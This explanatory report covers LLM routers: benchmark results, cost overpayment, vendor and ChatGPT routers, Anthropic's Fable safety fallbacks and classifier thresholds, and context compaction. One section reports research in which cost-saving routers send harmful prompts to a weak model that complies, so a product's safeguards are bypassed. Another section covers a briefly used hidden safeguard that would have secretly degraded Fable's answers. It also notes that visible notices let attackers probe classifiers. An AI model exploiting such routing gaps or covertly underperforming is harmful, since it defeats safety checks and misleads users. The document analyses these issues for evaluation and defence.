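| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Cost of the test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.5% | $52 |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | $19 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59 |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | $126 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111 |
| GraphRouter, set for accuracy | 67.8% | $150 |
| Avengers-Pro, set for accuracy | 68.6% | $133 |
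| Best model for each dataset | 69.2% | $126 |
| Oracle | 85.7% | $23 |

GraphRouter predicts results from a graph that links past queries to models. Like UniRoute, Avengers-Pro uses clusters of past queries, and it has no neural network to train. At a cheaper setting, Avengers-Pro matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost.

Moslem and Kelleher conclude in their survey that well-designed routers can outperform even the most powerful single model, and three routers in the table did. But the best of them, Avengers-Pro, beat the best single model by only 4%. About 70% of that gain came from SWE-Bench, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software. GPT-5 scored 16.7% on it and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.3%. Avengers-Pro learned to send such tasks to models other than GPT-5 and scored 35.2%. The rest of the gain came from a set of factual questions and a set of open-ended instructions.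 On the other seven datasets, GPT-5 was the best model, and the router scored slightly below it.

An engineer who knew these results could have written a rule to send bug fixes to Claude and most other tasks to GPT-5. Picking the best model for each dataset does better than every router in the table. Li and colleagues also suggest that much of the gain from routing comes from recognising broad subjects such as mathematics and code.

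The other part of the benchmark tests 20 open models, each with around 7 billion parameters, on 15 datasets. The best single model scored 68.0%, and the four leading routers scored between 70.3% and 71.9%, although they work in quite different ways. Replacing their embedding model with a much weaker one made little difference.

These routers did worst on queries that few models could answer. On 410 test queries, about 12% of the total, at most three of the 20 models were right. Avengers, the version of Avengers-Pro that ignores cost, picked a correct model for 24.6% of these queries. EmbedLLM, which represents each model as a list of numbers learned from its past results, did so for 23.2%. Both beat random choice, which would be right at most 15% of the time, but they missed more than three quarters of these queries. Some may be impossible for any router to get right reliably, because when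 only one model answers correctly, it may have guessed.

Li and colleagues also tested a commercial router from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. It averaged 49.7% on nine datasets and could not run the tenth, which tested tool use. On the same nine, GPT-5 averaged 65.6% and a random choice among the 13 flagship models averaged 55.0%. The router cost about 23% less than GPT-5. It chose from OpenRouter's own larger pool, which included GPT-5 but also older and weaker models, and customers could not change the pool at the time. The researchers counted a request as wrong if it still failed after ten retries, so unreliable service may have lowered the score as well.

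RouterArena, a platform that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares routers of this kind as finished products, each with its own pool of models. Li and colleagues object that RouterArena releases no results for individual prompts, and that comparing routers this way makes it impossible to separate a good router from a good pool. That second problem may not matter to a buyer, who gets the router and its pool together, but someone building a router needs to hold the pool fixed.

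### Why xRouteBench finds a larger gain

In August 2026 Feng and colleagues reported that learned routers did 14.6% better than the strongest fixed model. The routers chose from a pool of 18 open-weight models. Their benchmark, xRouteBench, has 4,767 test queries, including general text questions, questions about long past conversations, descriptions of images and video, time series and personal preferences.

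The difference from LLMRouterBench comes mostly from the baseline. Feng and colleagues compared the routers with two fixed rules. One always calls the smallest model by number of parameters, and the other always calls the largest. The largest model is not necessarily the best, and it did worse than the smallest on four of the seven test sets scored for correctness.

The 14.6% also matches the results for only one group of queries, the general text questions, where a router called RouterDC scored 80.56 and the largest model scored 70.29. RouterDC had the highest score of about a dozen routers on those questions, and picking it after seeing the results overstates its advantage. RouterDC averaged 36.32 over all seven sets, below both fixed rules.

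The study includes a better stand-in for the best single model. EloRouter always calls the model with the highest overall rating, based on pairwise comparisons in the training data, regardless of the query. It averaged 44.68 over the seven sets. Only two of the eight single-choice routers that use the query scored higher. The best of them, GraphRouter, scored 45.46, a gain of 1.7%, which is smaller than Avengers-Pro's gain over GPT-5. Even this gain is uncertain, because the average gives every set equal weight and the video set has only 27 questions, so one more correct answer there raises a router's average by about half a point.

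The same trick would work on LLMRouterBench. The most expensive flagship model by list price was Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 47.3%. Avengers-Pro's gain would be 45% if it were measured against Claude Sonnet 4 instead of GPT-5.

Routers also have more to gain in some pools than in others. GPT-5 led on seven of the ten flagship datasets, so a router could gain on only the other three. The general text questions in xRouteBench come from 13 sources, including trivia, mathematics and programming, and using different models for them could raise a router's score by ten points. A developer with mixed traffic and models with different strengths may therefore gain more from routing than one with a single dominant model. To find out, the developer has to run every model in the pool on a sample of real traffic, since they can't tell which is best from size or price.

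### How routers fail and how to notice

Routers can send queries to an expensive model when a cheaper one would have answered correctly. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) raised the budget per query step by step on RouterBench, an older benchmark with 11 models. As the budget grew, several routers ended up sending nearly every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An oracle that chose the cheapest correct model used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

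Lai and colleagues call it overpayment when a router picks a model that is good enough while a cheaper one would have been equally good. On three of their four benchmarks, more than 93% of queries offered a chance to overpay. To see why routers took it, they split each model's score into its average over all queries and the part that varies with the query:

$$S_i(x) = \bar S_i + r_i(x)$$

They then looked at queries on which an expensive and a cheap model did equally well. Three types of router preferred the expensive model in 79% to 98% of these cases. When the researchers kept only the average $\bar S_i$, the preference stayed at 93% or more. When they kept only $r_i(x)$, it fell to just under 50%, about what chance would produce. The routers had learned that GPT-4 is generally better and favored it even when the cheap model did just as well. The problem appears at higher budgets because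 these routers choose the highest-scoring model that fits the budget and ignore price differences below that limit.

Subtracting a price from every score doesn't fully solve the problem. In tests by Lai and colleagues, a router trained that way never reached the strongest model's accuracy on any benchmark. Their router, EquiRouter, favors the better model when quality differs and the cheaper one when it doesn't. It matched the strongest model at savings of 5% to 22%. On RouterBench, five of the seven established routers they tested didn't match GPT-4 at any budget, and the other two matched it at savings of 2.5% and 0.5%. The five included Avengers-Pro, which ranked first in LLMRouterBench. Lai and colleagues trained on 40% of the queries instead of 70% and used different models, so a router's rank on one benchmark is weak evidence about its rank on another.

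An operator can detect overpayment by plotting both accuracy and the share of calls that go to the most expensive model against the budget. If the share keeps rising after accuracy levels off, the router is wasting money.

A router can do much worse than a single model on an unfamiliar kind of query. In xRouteBench, a separate model turned geometry diagrams into written descriptions so that text-only models could attempt the problems. These descriptions read quite differently from ordinary questions. RouterDC, the best router on general text, scored 16.39 on these problems, while always calling the largest model scored 37.70 and EloRouter scored 45.90. An overall average can hide such a drop if the new kind of query is still rare. Operators can see the drop by breaking results down by query type and by week, provided they also keep running the best single model on a sample of the same traffic.

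Companies release and retire models faster than many teams retrain routers, so a router's pool of models can go stale. Moslem and Kelleher note that EmbedLLM needs retraining before it can use a new model, while ICL-Router only needs the new model's results on a representative set of queries. Retired models can also cause problems. Feng and colleagues left one component of a multi-agent system untrained because the training required live answers from models that were no longer available. One sign of a stale pool is a new model that gets almost no traffic. A more important sign is a new model that beats the whole router when used alone. Because the best single model changes, the comparison needs repeating after every major release. The pool need not be large, though. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's score rose quickly as they added the first models and then levelled off, and that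 a few models chosen for accuracy gave a better result than the same number chosen at random.

**Unequal harm from errors.** All the measures above count every wrong answer the same. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are about drug interactions, and a mistake on one of these does 50 times as much harm as any other mistake. A single model makes 100 mistakes, one of them about drugs, so its total harm is 99 + 50 = 149. A router makes only 90 mistakes, but five are about drugs, so its total is 85 + 250 = 335. The router is more accurate but does more than twice the harm. To catch this, the tester has to decide before the test how much each kind of mistake counts, and include enough high-harm questions to measure the error rate on them. With only 20, the difference between one mistake and five could easily be chance.

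### What vendors report about their own routers

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has tried to include the stakes of a request in the routing decision. It announced its Auto Router on September 30 in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). A classifier assesses each request, and the router weighs the expected quality of the answer against the price of the tokens. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026), the classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ adds that practitioners have questioned how well the router can keep track of the stakes over a long agent session. A dangerous task may contain many steps that each look harmless.

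In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten percentage points lower. If Opus 5.5 costs $1 per task, the router saves about $6.70 over ten tasks and fails on one more of them, on average. Opus 5.5 is therefore cheaper overall if finding and repairing a failure costs more than about $6.70. The benchmark results also don't show whether another single model, or a random split of tasks between models, would have done as well for the same money.

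Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports that its router increases users' satisfaction and cuts costs relative to Opus 4.8. The router uses the current turn, recent tool calls and other parts of the conversation. A predictor named Compass first predicts whether the turn is simple enough for a cheaper model, and harder turns go to one of several frontier models. Cursor bases these choices on how models perform in developers' real work rather than on benchmark scores, which reduces the risk that test queries differ from real ones. But satisfaction is an imperfect measure of whether code is correct, because a bug may appear long after the developer has accepted the answer.

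Microsoft's model router, part of its Azure cloud service, has modes that favour quality, low cost or a balance of the two. Each mode trades accuracy against cost differently, so a result for one mode is weak evidence about the others.

### ChatGPT's router, August 2025 to September 2026

The most widely used router so far is probably the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025, which chose between ChatGPT's fast and reasoning models. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI kept training it on users' manual switches between models, how often users preferred a response, and measured correctness.

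The launch of GPT-5 was an accidental test of what a router contributes. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the automatic switcher had been broken for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Users had formed an opinion of the new model while the router, a separate component, was broken.

That month, Altman also reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and that the share among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan had risen from 7% to 24%. Before the launch, people had to select a reasoning model themselves. These are shares of users, not messages, so someone who sent 30 messages and got one reasoned answer is counted as a reasoning-model user.

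In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for users on the Free and low-priced Go plans. They then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they asked for reasoning. One unnamed person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. WIRED also said that reasoning models cost much more to run and can take minutes to answer, and that most consumers don't want to wait even for a better answer.

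The router lasted longer for paying users. OpenAI turned automatic switching into a setting in March 2026 and removed it from the Plus and Pro plans in September, while the Business plan kept a version. By then the reason may have been technical. Most of the effort levels offered with GPT-6 run on one model, and a product has less need to choose between two models when one can answer either quickly or slowly.

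The case is good evidence that a router can change what people use, since automatic switching brought reasoning to many people who had never selected it. It also suggests that a router can improve some answers and still make a product less popular, if the delay bothers people more than the better answers please them. The same conflict between quality and speed affects a router trained on users' behaviour, because someone who switches from the reasoning model to the fast one may have received a bad answer or just been impatient, and the log looks the same in both cases.

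It is much weaker evidence about whether the router made ChatGPT's answers better or worse. The published figures count users, and people can leave a product because it is slow, because it is wrong or because a competitor has released something new. Free users also moved to a newer model in the same month that they lost the router, so comparing answers from before and after would mix the effects of the two changes. To measure the router's effect on quality, researchers would need to send the same requests to the router, the fast model alone and the reasoning model alone, then have graders score the answers without knowing which setup produced them.

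## Sending risky or sensitive requests to another model

The routers described so far balance the quality of an answer against price and speed. A product can also switch models to prevent harm. When a request to one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models looks dangerous, the application sends it to a weaker model, which is less useful to someone planning an attack. OpenAI has sent messages from ChatGPT users who seem to be in acute distress to a model it considered more careful. Both kinds of switch depend on a classifier that has to find a few such messages among many ordinary ones.

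### How the Claude Fable fallbacks work

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They have the same weights, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos, while Fable is open to everyone and runs behind extra safety classifiers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic argued that users are much better off with an answer from its next-best model, then Claude Opus 4.8, than with a refusal.

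Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists three subjects that now lead to a fallback: offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware; dual-use biology, such as work in virology, toxicology and drug design that could serve medicine or weapons; and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. At launch, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning also went to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic now blocks them outright because competitors could use that reasoning to train a copy of the model.

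Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives similar rules for the Opus models, the tier below Fable.

| Model the user selected | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
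| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback | No fallback |

The choice of replacement model depends on which model is weak enough in the request's subject. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5 but also better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable's. That is probably why Fable's biology requests go to Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. If a user attaches a toxicology paper and asks Fable to tidy up the reference list, the paper could trigger a fallback even though the user typed nothing about poisons. Two people can therefore type the same message and get answers from different models, so the choice of model in the formula for the whole system, $r(m \mid x, c)$, depends on the context $c$ as well as the request $x$.

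In the apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable. Users can do this at any time, but the flagged text is still in the conversation history, where the classifiers may flag it again. One flag early in a long conversation can therefore move much of the later work to Opus. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they decide whether to send it to a less capable model.

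Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they set one up. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a blocked request returns code 200, which normally means success, and gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could treat this as an ordinary answer. The developer has to request the fallback in every call, including retries and calls by subagents, which are agents that handle parts of a larger task. If one agent's request triggers a classifier, only that agent moves from Fable to Opus.

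A classifier can also fire while Fable is partway through an answer. If the developer has set up the fallback on Anthropic's servers, Opus continues from where Fable stopped, so the reader gets one answer written by two models. Fallbacks can also affect test scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how they complicated independent tests of Fable 5.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Under Anthropic's original safeguard against building frontier models, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively, instead of passing them to a fallback model. The company disclosed this in Fable's system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, and said users would not be notified. The original passage, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the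 model's internal activations in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release, and Goldman (2026) collected several of their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that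 concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress, including in medicine.

Some of these objections are to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, and called the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Howard's objection applies equally to a visible safeguard. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the category.

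Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and began sending these requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) dates the change to June 11. Anthropic kept the restriction itself because, according to the same document, it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without equally strong safeguards. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but they do little to stop the developers most willing to break them.

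Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. A visible notice shows people which requests trigger the classifier, so attackers can use it to look for gaps. To withstand this, the classifier has to catch a wider range of requests than a hidden one would, and it will flag more harmless requests as a result. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

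Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but thinks it leaves out the harm done by suspicion. If 3% of requests come from people who worry that Anthropic is secretly weakening their answers, that does more damage than openly switching models on 0.3% of requests, even though 0.3% is ten times the share Anthropic meant to affect. The worry would have been hard to dispel, because a researcher who got a poor answer about training a model could not have known whether Fable lacked the ability, had produced an unlucky sample or was being limited by the safeguard. With a labelled fallback, the researcher at least knows which model wrote the answer.

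### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a good classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so 8.7% of its flags are correct.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, called the base rate. Let $s$ be the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags. The probability that a flagged request is dangerous is

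$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Catching more of the dangerous requests barely changes the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier in the example caught all 1,000, that share would be only 9.1%. Halving the false positive rate to 0.5% instead would raise it to 16%.

The chance of a false positive can also be much higher per session than per request. With a 1% false positive rate per request and independent errors, a session of five harmless requests has about a 5% chance of at least one flag, and an agent's session of 50 requests has about a 40% chance. Real errors are correlated, because each check covers much of the same context as the one before, so the true figures would be lower. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and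 mistaken flags, and a developer running long agent sessions should expect a different rate.

### What moving the threshold costs each side

A classifier scores each request, and its operator chooses the score above which a request counts as dangerous. The table shows three hypothetical settings for the same million requests.

| Setting | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
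|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Strict | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one catches 150 more dangerous requests and flags 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 60 for each extra catch. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches only 40 more dangerous requests and flags 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each extra catch.

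Whether this is worth it depends on the stakes. Let $L$ be the loss when a harmless user gets a weaker answer, and $H$ the harm prevented when a dangerous request goes to the weaker model. If $p$ is the probability that a particular request is dangerous, the product should switch models when

$$p\,H > (1-p)\,L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+H}$$

Moving from middle to strict is therefore justified only if $H$ is more than 999 times $L$. This may well be true of help with a biological weapon, but it is much harder to argue that it is true of help with minor malware.

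A fallback makes $L$ smaller than a refusal would, because the harmless user loses only the difference between Fable's answer and Opus's, which may be nothing for an everyday question. The company can then justify a stricter threshold. But $H$ gets smaller too, because the dangerous user also receives an answer. If the weaker model could help with the attack just as well, switching would not prevent any harm. The weaker model therefore needs its own safeguards, and Anthropic can block a request on Opus after it falls back from Fable.

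Anthropic deliberately flags some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June it added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It later relaxed some of the rules. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 can.

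False positives mostly affect people who work in the restricted subjects. A virologist may see fallbacks all day, and Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research. False positives can also cost users money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before the model had written anything. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it now charges for those it blocks in three categories: biology, model development and attempts to extract reasoning. It says these categories have the fewest false positives.

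A company can reduce the burden on professionals by verifying who they are. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, and their members work with looser safeguards. If the checks on applicants work, dangerous requests are rarer among members than among the public, so the same request is less likely to be dangerous when a member sends it. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers signals of how far it can trust an account when it refines its safeguards.

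### The August 2026 change to the biology classifier

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company feared that Fable could significantly help a malicious actor develop a biological weapon. Dangerous work can be hard to distinguish from medical research. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

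Anthropic's biology classifier works from a written set of rules called a constitution. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

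The improvement should be most noticeable to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means or a question about ibuprofen and warfarin. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

An 85% drop in fallbacks could come from a better classifier or just a more lenient one. In the example with a million requests, an 85% cut would leave 1,641 flags. If every flag removed had been on a harmless request, the classifier would still catch 950 dangerous ones, and 58% of its flags would be correct. But moving from the middle to the lenient setting would cut flags by 84%, and the classifier would then miss 200 dangerous requests instead of 50. Anthropic's description suggests some of each, since the company says that the classifier got better at telling harmless from dual-use requests and that it now allows some requests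 inside the old safety margin. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to measure the share of dangerous requests caught before and after the change, using the same set of requests.

### ChatGPT's switch for sensitive conversations

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* in September 2025 that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. These included conversations in which its system detected acute distress. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. The switch was meant to give the user a better answer, whereas Fable's fallbacks move a request to a weaker model to withhold a capability.

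Users noticed the change later that month and reacted strongly, especially those who had chosen the older GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch was a test that applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder criticised OpenAI for not notifying users when a switch happened. A user who didn't ask could easily mistake a sudden change of tone for a change in the model they had chosen.

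In October 2025, OpenAI switched to sending sensitive messages to the fast GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) gives speed as the reason. OpenAI had just updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

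Improving the default model makes a safety switch less valuable. Suppose the default model handles 10% of messages from distressed users badly and a more careful model only 2%. If the classifier catches 80% of these messages, the system handles 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%, of them badly, so the switch prevents almost two thirds of the failures. If training then lowers the default model's rate to 3%, the system's rate falls to 2.2%, only 0.8 points lower than it would be without the switch. Training also improves responses to the messages that the classifier misses.

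OpenAI kept working on the default model in 2026, using earlier context and what it calls safety summaries. It reported that in tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These are relative gains on conversations designed to be difficult, so they are weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

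The safety switch remained on the Plus and Pro plans after the quality router was gone. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote on its help page that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". The page doesn't list the subjects that trigger a switch or the model that takes over, so it is unclear how much of the 2025 arrangement remained.

### When a cost-saving router makes answers less safe

A router built to save money can send harmful requests to the model least able to refuse them. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Aly Kassem and colleagues tested for this with their DSC (Diverse, Simple and Categorized) benchmark. They gave 50 harmful prompts to three of the preference-trained RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral 7B as the weak one. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, each with its own pair of models.

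| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the strong model |
|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 classifier | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% |

GPT-4o refused every harmful request that was stated plainly, while Mistral 7B complied with all of them. The matrix factorisation router sent 48 of the 50 prompts to Mistral. At those rates, a product using this router would comply with 96% of such requests, compared with about half if it chose between the two models at random and none if it used only GPT-4o.

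The routers seem to have responded more to the type of request than to its difficulty. The BERT router sent all the easy programming problems to GPT-4o, although the weak model, Mistral, could have solved them. It is less clear why harmful prompts went to Mistral. The researchers found that 45 of the 48 prompts sent there closely resembled training examples that also went to the weak model. But they also write that the training data mostly assigned such prompts to the strong model.

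With only 50 prompts, the exact percentages are uncertain. The models are also old, and a newer small model might refuse plainly harmful requests as reliably as a large one. But a router that predicts which answer people will prefer, or which model can solve a task, still doesn't assess whether the request should be answered at all. A developer can run a safety classifier before the router, as in the medicine example, and keep any model that fails basic safety tests out of the pool.

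Another approach is to have the router predict which model is least likely to give a harmful answer. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested this in *False Floors*, using 393 requests in seven categories and answers from 44 models. They trained the routers on some categories and tested them on others, since a safety router will meet kinds of request that its developers did not foresee. As a baseline, they sent every request to the model that had been least harmful in the training categories. With two models to choose from, the baseline model gave harmful answers to 23.0% of requests on average and the router to 22.3%. With all 44, the figures were 11.3% and 8.2%. In most pools of models, the router sent every test request to the baseline model.

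The choice of baseline mattered more here than in LLMRouterBench. If the researchers had picked the best single model after seeing the test results, its harm rate would have been 18.7% for pairs of models and zero for the full pool, and the router would have looked worse than a single model. Bhatti and Vaddina also found that the model with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, so a test that counts only harmful answers will favour models that refuse too much.

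A safety router that picks a model before an agent starts work cannot take account of harmful text that may appear in web pages and files the agent opens later. On a set of agent tasks where most models already did little harm, even a perfect router of this kind would have lowered the harm rate by at most two percentage points. Fable's classifiers can take account of text that arrives later because they check the whole context again on every request.

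## Testing what the conversation so far does to the answers

A model processes its whole context on every request, so anything earlier in the conversation, including the model's own mistakes, can affect the next answer. The application controls how much of that history the context includes.

### Resending, cutting or summarising the history

The simplest method is to resend everything. No detail is lost, but the cost grows with the square of the number of turns (a turn is one user message and the reply). If each turn adds $k$ tokens, then by turn $n$ the application has resent

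$$k\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens of history. At 500 tokens per turn, that comes to 390,000 tokens by turn 40, for a conversation only 20,000 tokens long. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but Singh, Tu and colleagues, in *MT-OSC*, point out that a long history also slows the answers and uses up the context window. Their method condenses the history in the background.

Cutting the oldest messages keeps the recent ones word for word, but often removes the user's goal and the rules they set at the start. If the application in the medicine example cut the messages about ibuprofen, "this medicine" would no longer refer to anything. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compares ways of shortening a context. Removing only irrelevant passages until a quarter of the text was left raised Haiku's score on a long-document benchmark from 0.196 to 0.279. Cutting the middle regardless of content lowered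 scores, mainly because it removed facts the questions were about.

Compaction replaces earlier messages with a summary written by a model. It keeps the main points but may drop a figure or condition that the user mentioned once. In a long task the application may do this several times, and each new summary builds on the last, so a lost detail usually stays lost. Suppose a user has stated ten requirements, and each has a 97% chance of surviving any one summary. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten survive five summaries is

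$$0.97^{10 \times 5} \approx 0.22$$

After one summary, the chance that all ten requirements survive is 74%. For all ten to survive five summaries 95% of the time, each would need a 99.9% chance of surviving each summary. Real losses are probably correlated, since a summary that drops one formatting rule may drop the others too. If the ten requirements always survived or disappeared together, the chance of keeping them all through five summaries would be 86%. An application can avoid the problem by copying requirements word for word into a block that it never summarises.

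Much of the history may be unnecessary. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took real chats and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer later messages with different amounts of history. A GPT-5 judge compared the answers. Keeping every user message but summarizing each earlier answer in one sentence often worked as well as the full history or better, and so did keeping only the last exchange. These reduced versions used roughly an eighth of the context. Removing all the history made answers much worse, although 36.4% of the later messages made sense alone. Summarizing only the model's answers also protects the user's requirements, because the user's messages stay intact.

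Models differ in how well they handle compaction. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether an agent can still use earlier evidence after a long history and again after compaction. GPT-5 gave properly supported answers to 76 of 100 questions at all three stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse as the history grew and slightly worse again after compaction, while Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, also got worse as the history grew but recovered much of the loss after compaction. After compaction, GPT-5 used tools to look up evidence in a quarter of its calls. An application that compacts the history should therefore keep the original where the model can search it.

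### One task spread over several messages

People often begin with a vague request and add details later. To measure how much this harms a model's answers, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete prompts from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One school mathematics problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later pieces add the rate, the target and the melting.

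GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, rephrased it and sent it. The tested model received any tool list or database description it needed, but wasn't told that details would arrive gradually. The software scored each attempt at a full solution, and the conversation ended when one was right or the pieces ran out. A model could therefore make several attempts and get credit for the best one, whereas with the complete prompt it had only one. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found simulation errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

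The researchers tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task. Each model attempted each prompt ten times in each of three conditions: the complete prompt, the prompt split into pieces and listed in one message, and the same pieces spread over several turns. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

| Task | Complete prompt | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
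|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came over several turns. Scores fell by an average of 39% compared with the complete prompt. They fell by only 4.9% when models received the pieces as a list, so rewording explains little of the fall. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a prompt into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. The exception was translation, where each new piece only added sentences to translate and left the earlier work valid.

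Laban and colleagues divided the fall into lower ability and lower reliability. Let $S$ be the scores from the ten runs of one prompt, and $Q_{90}$ and $Q_{10}$ their 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability $A$ and unreliability $U$ are

$$A = Q_{90}(S) \qquad U = Q_{90}(S) - Q_{10}(S)$$

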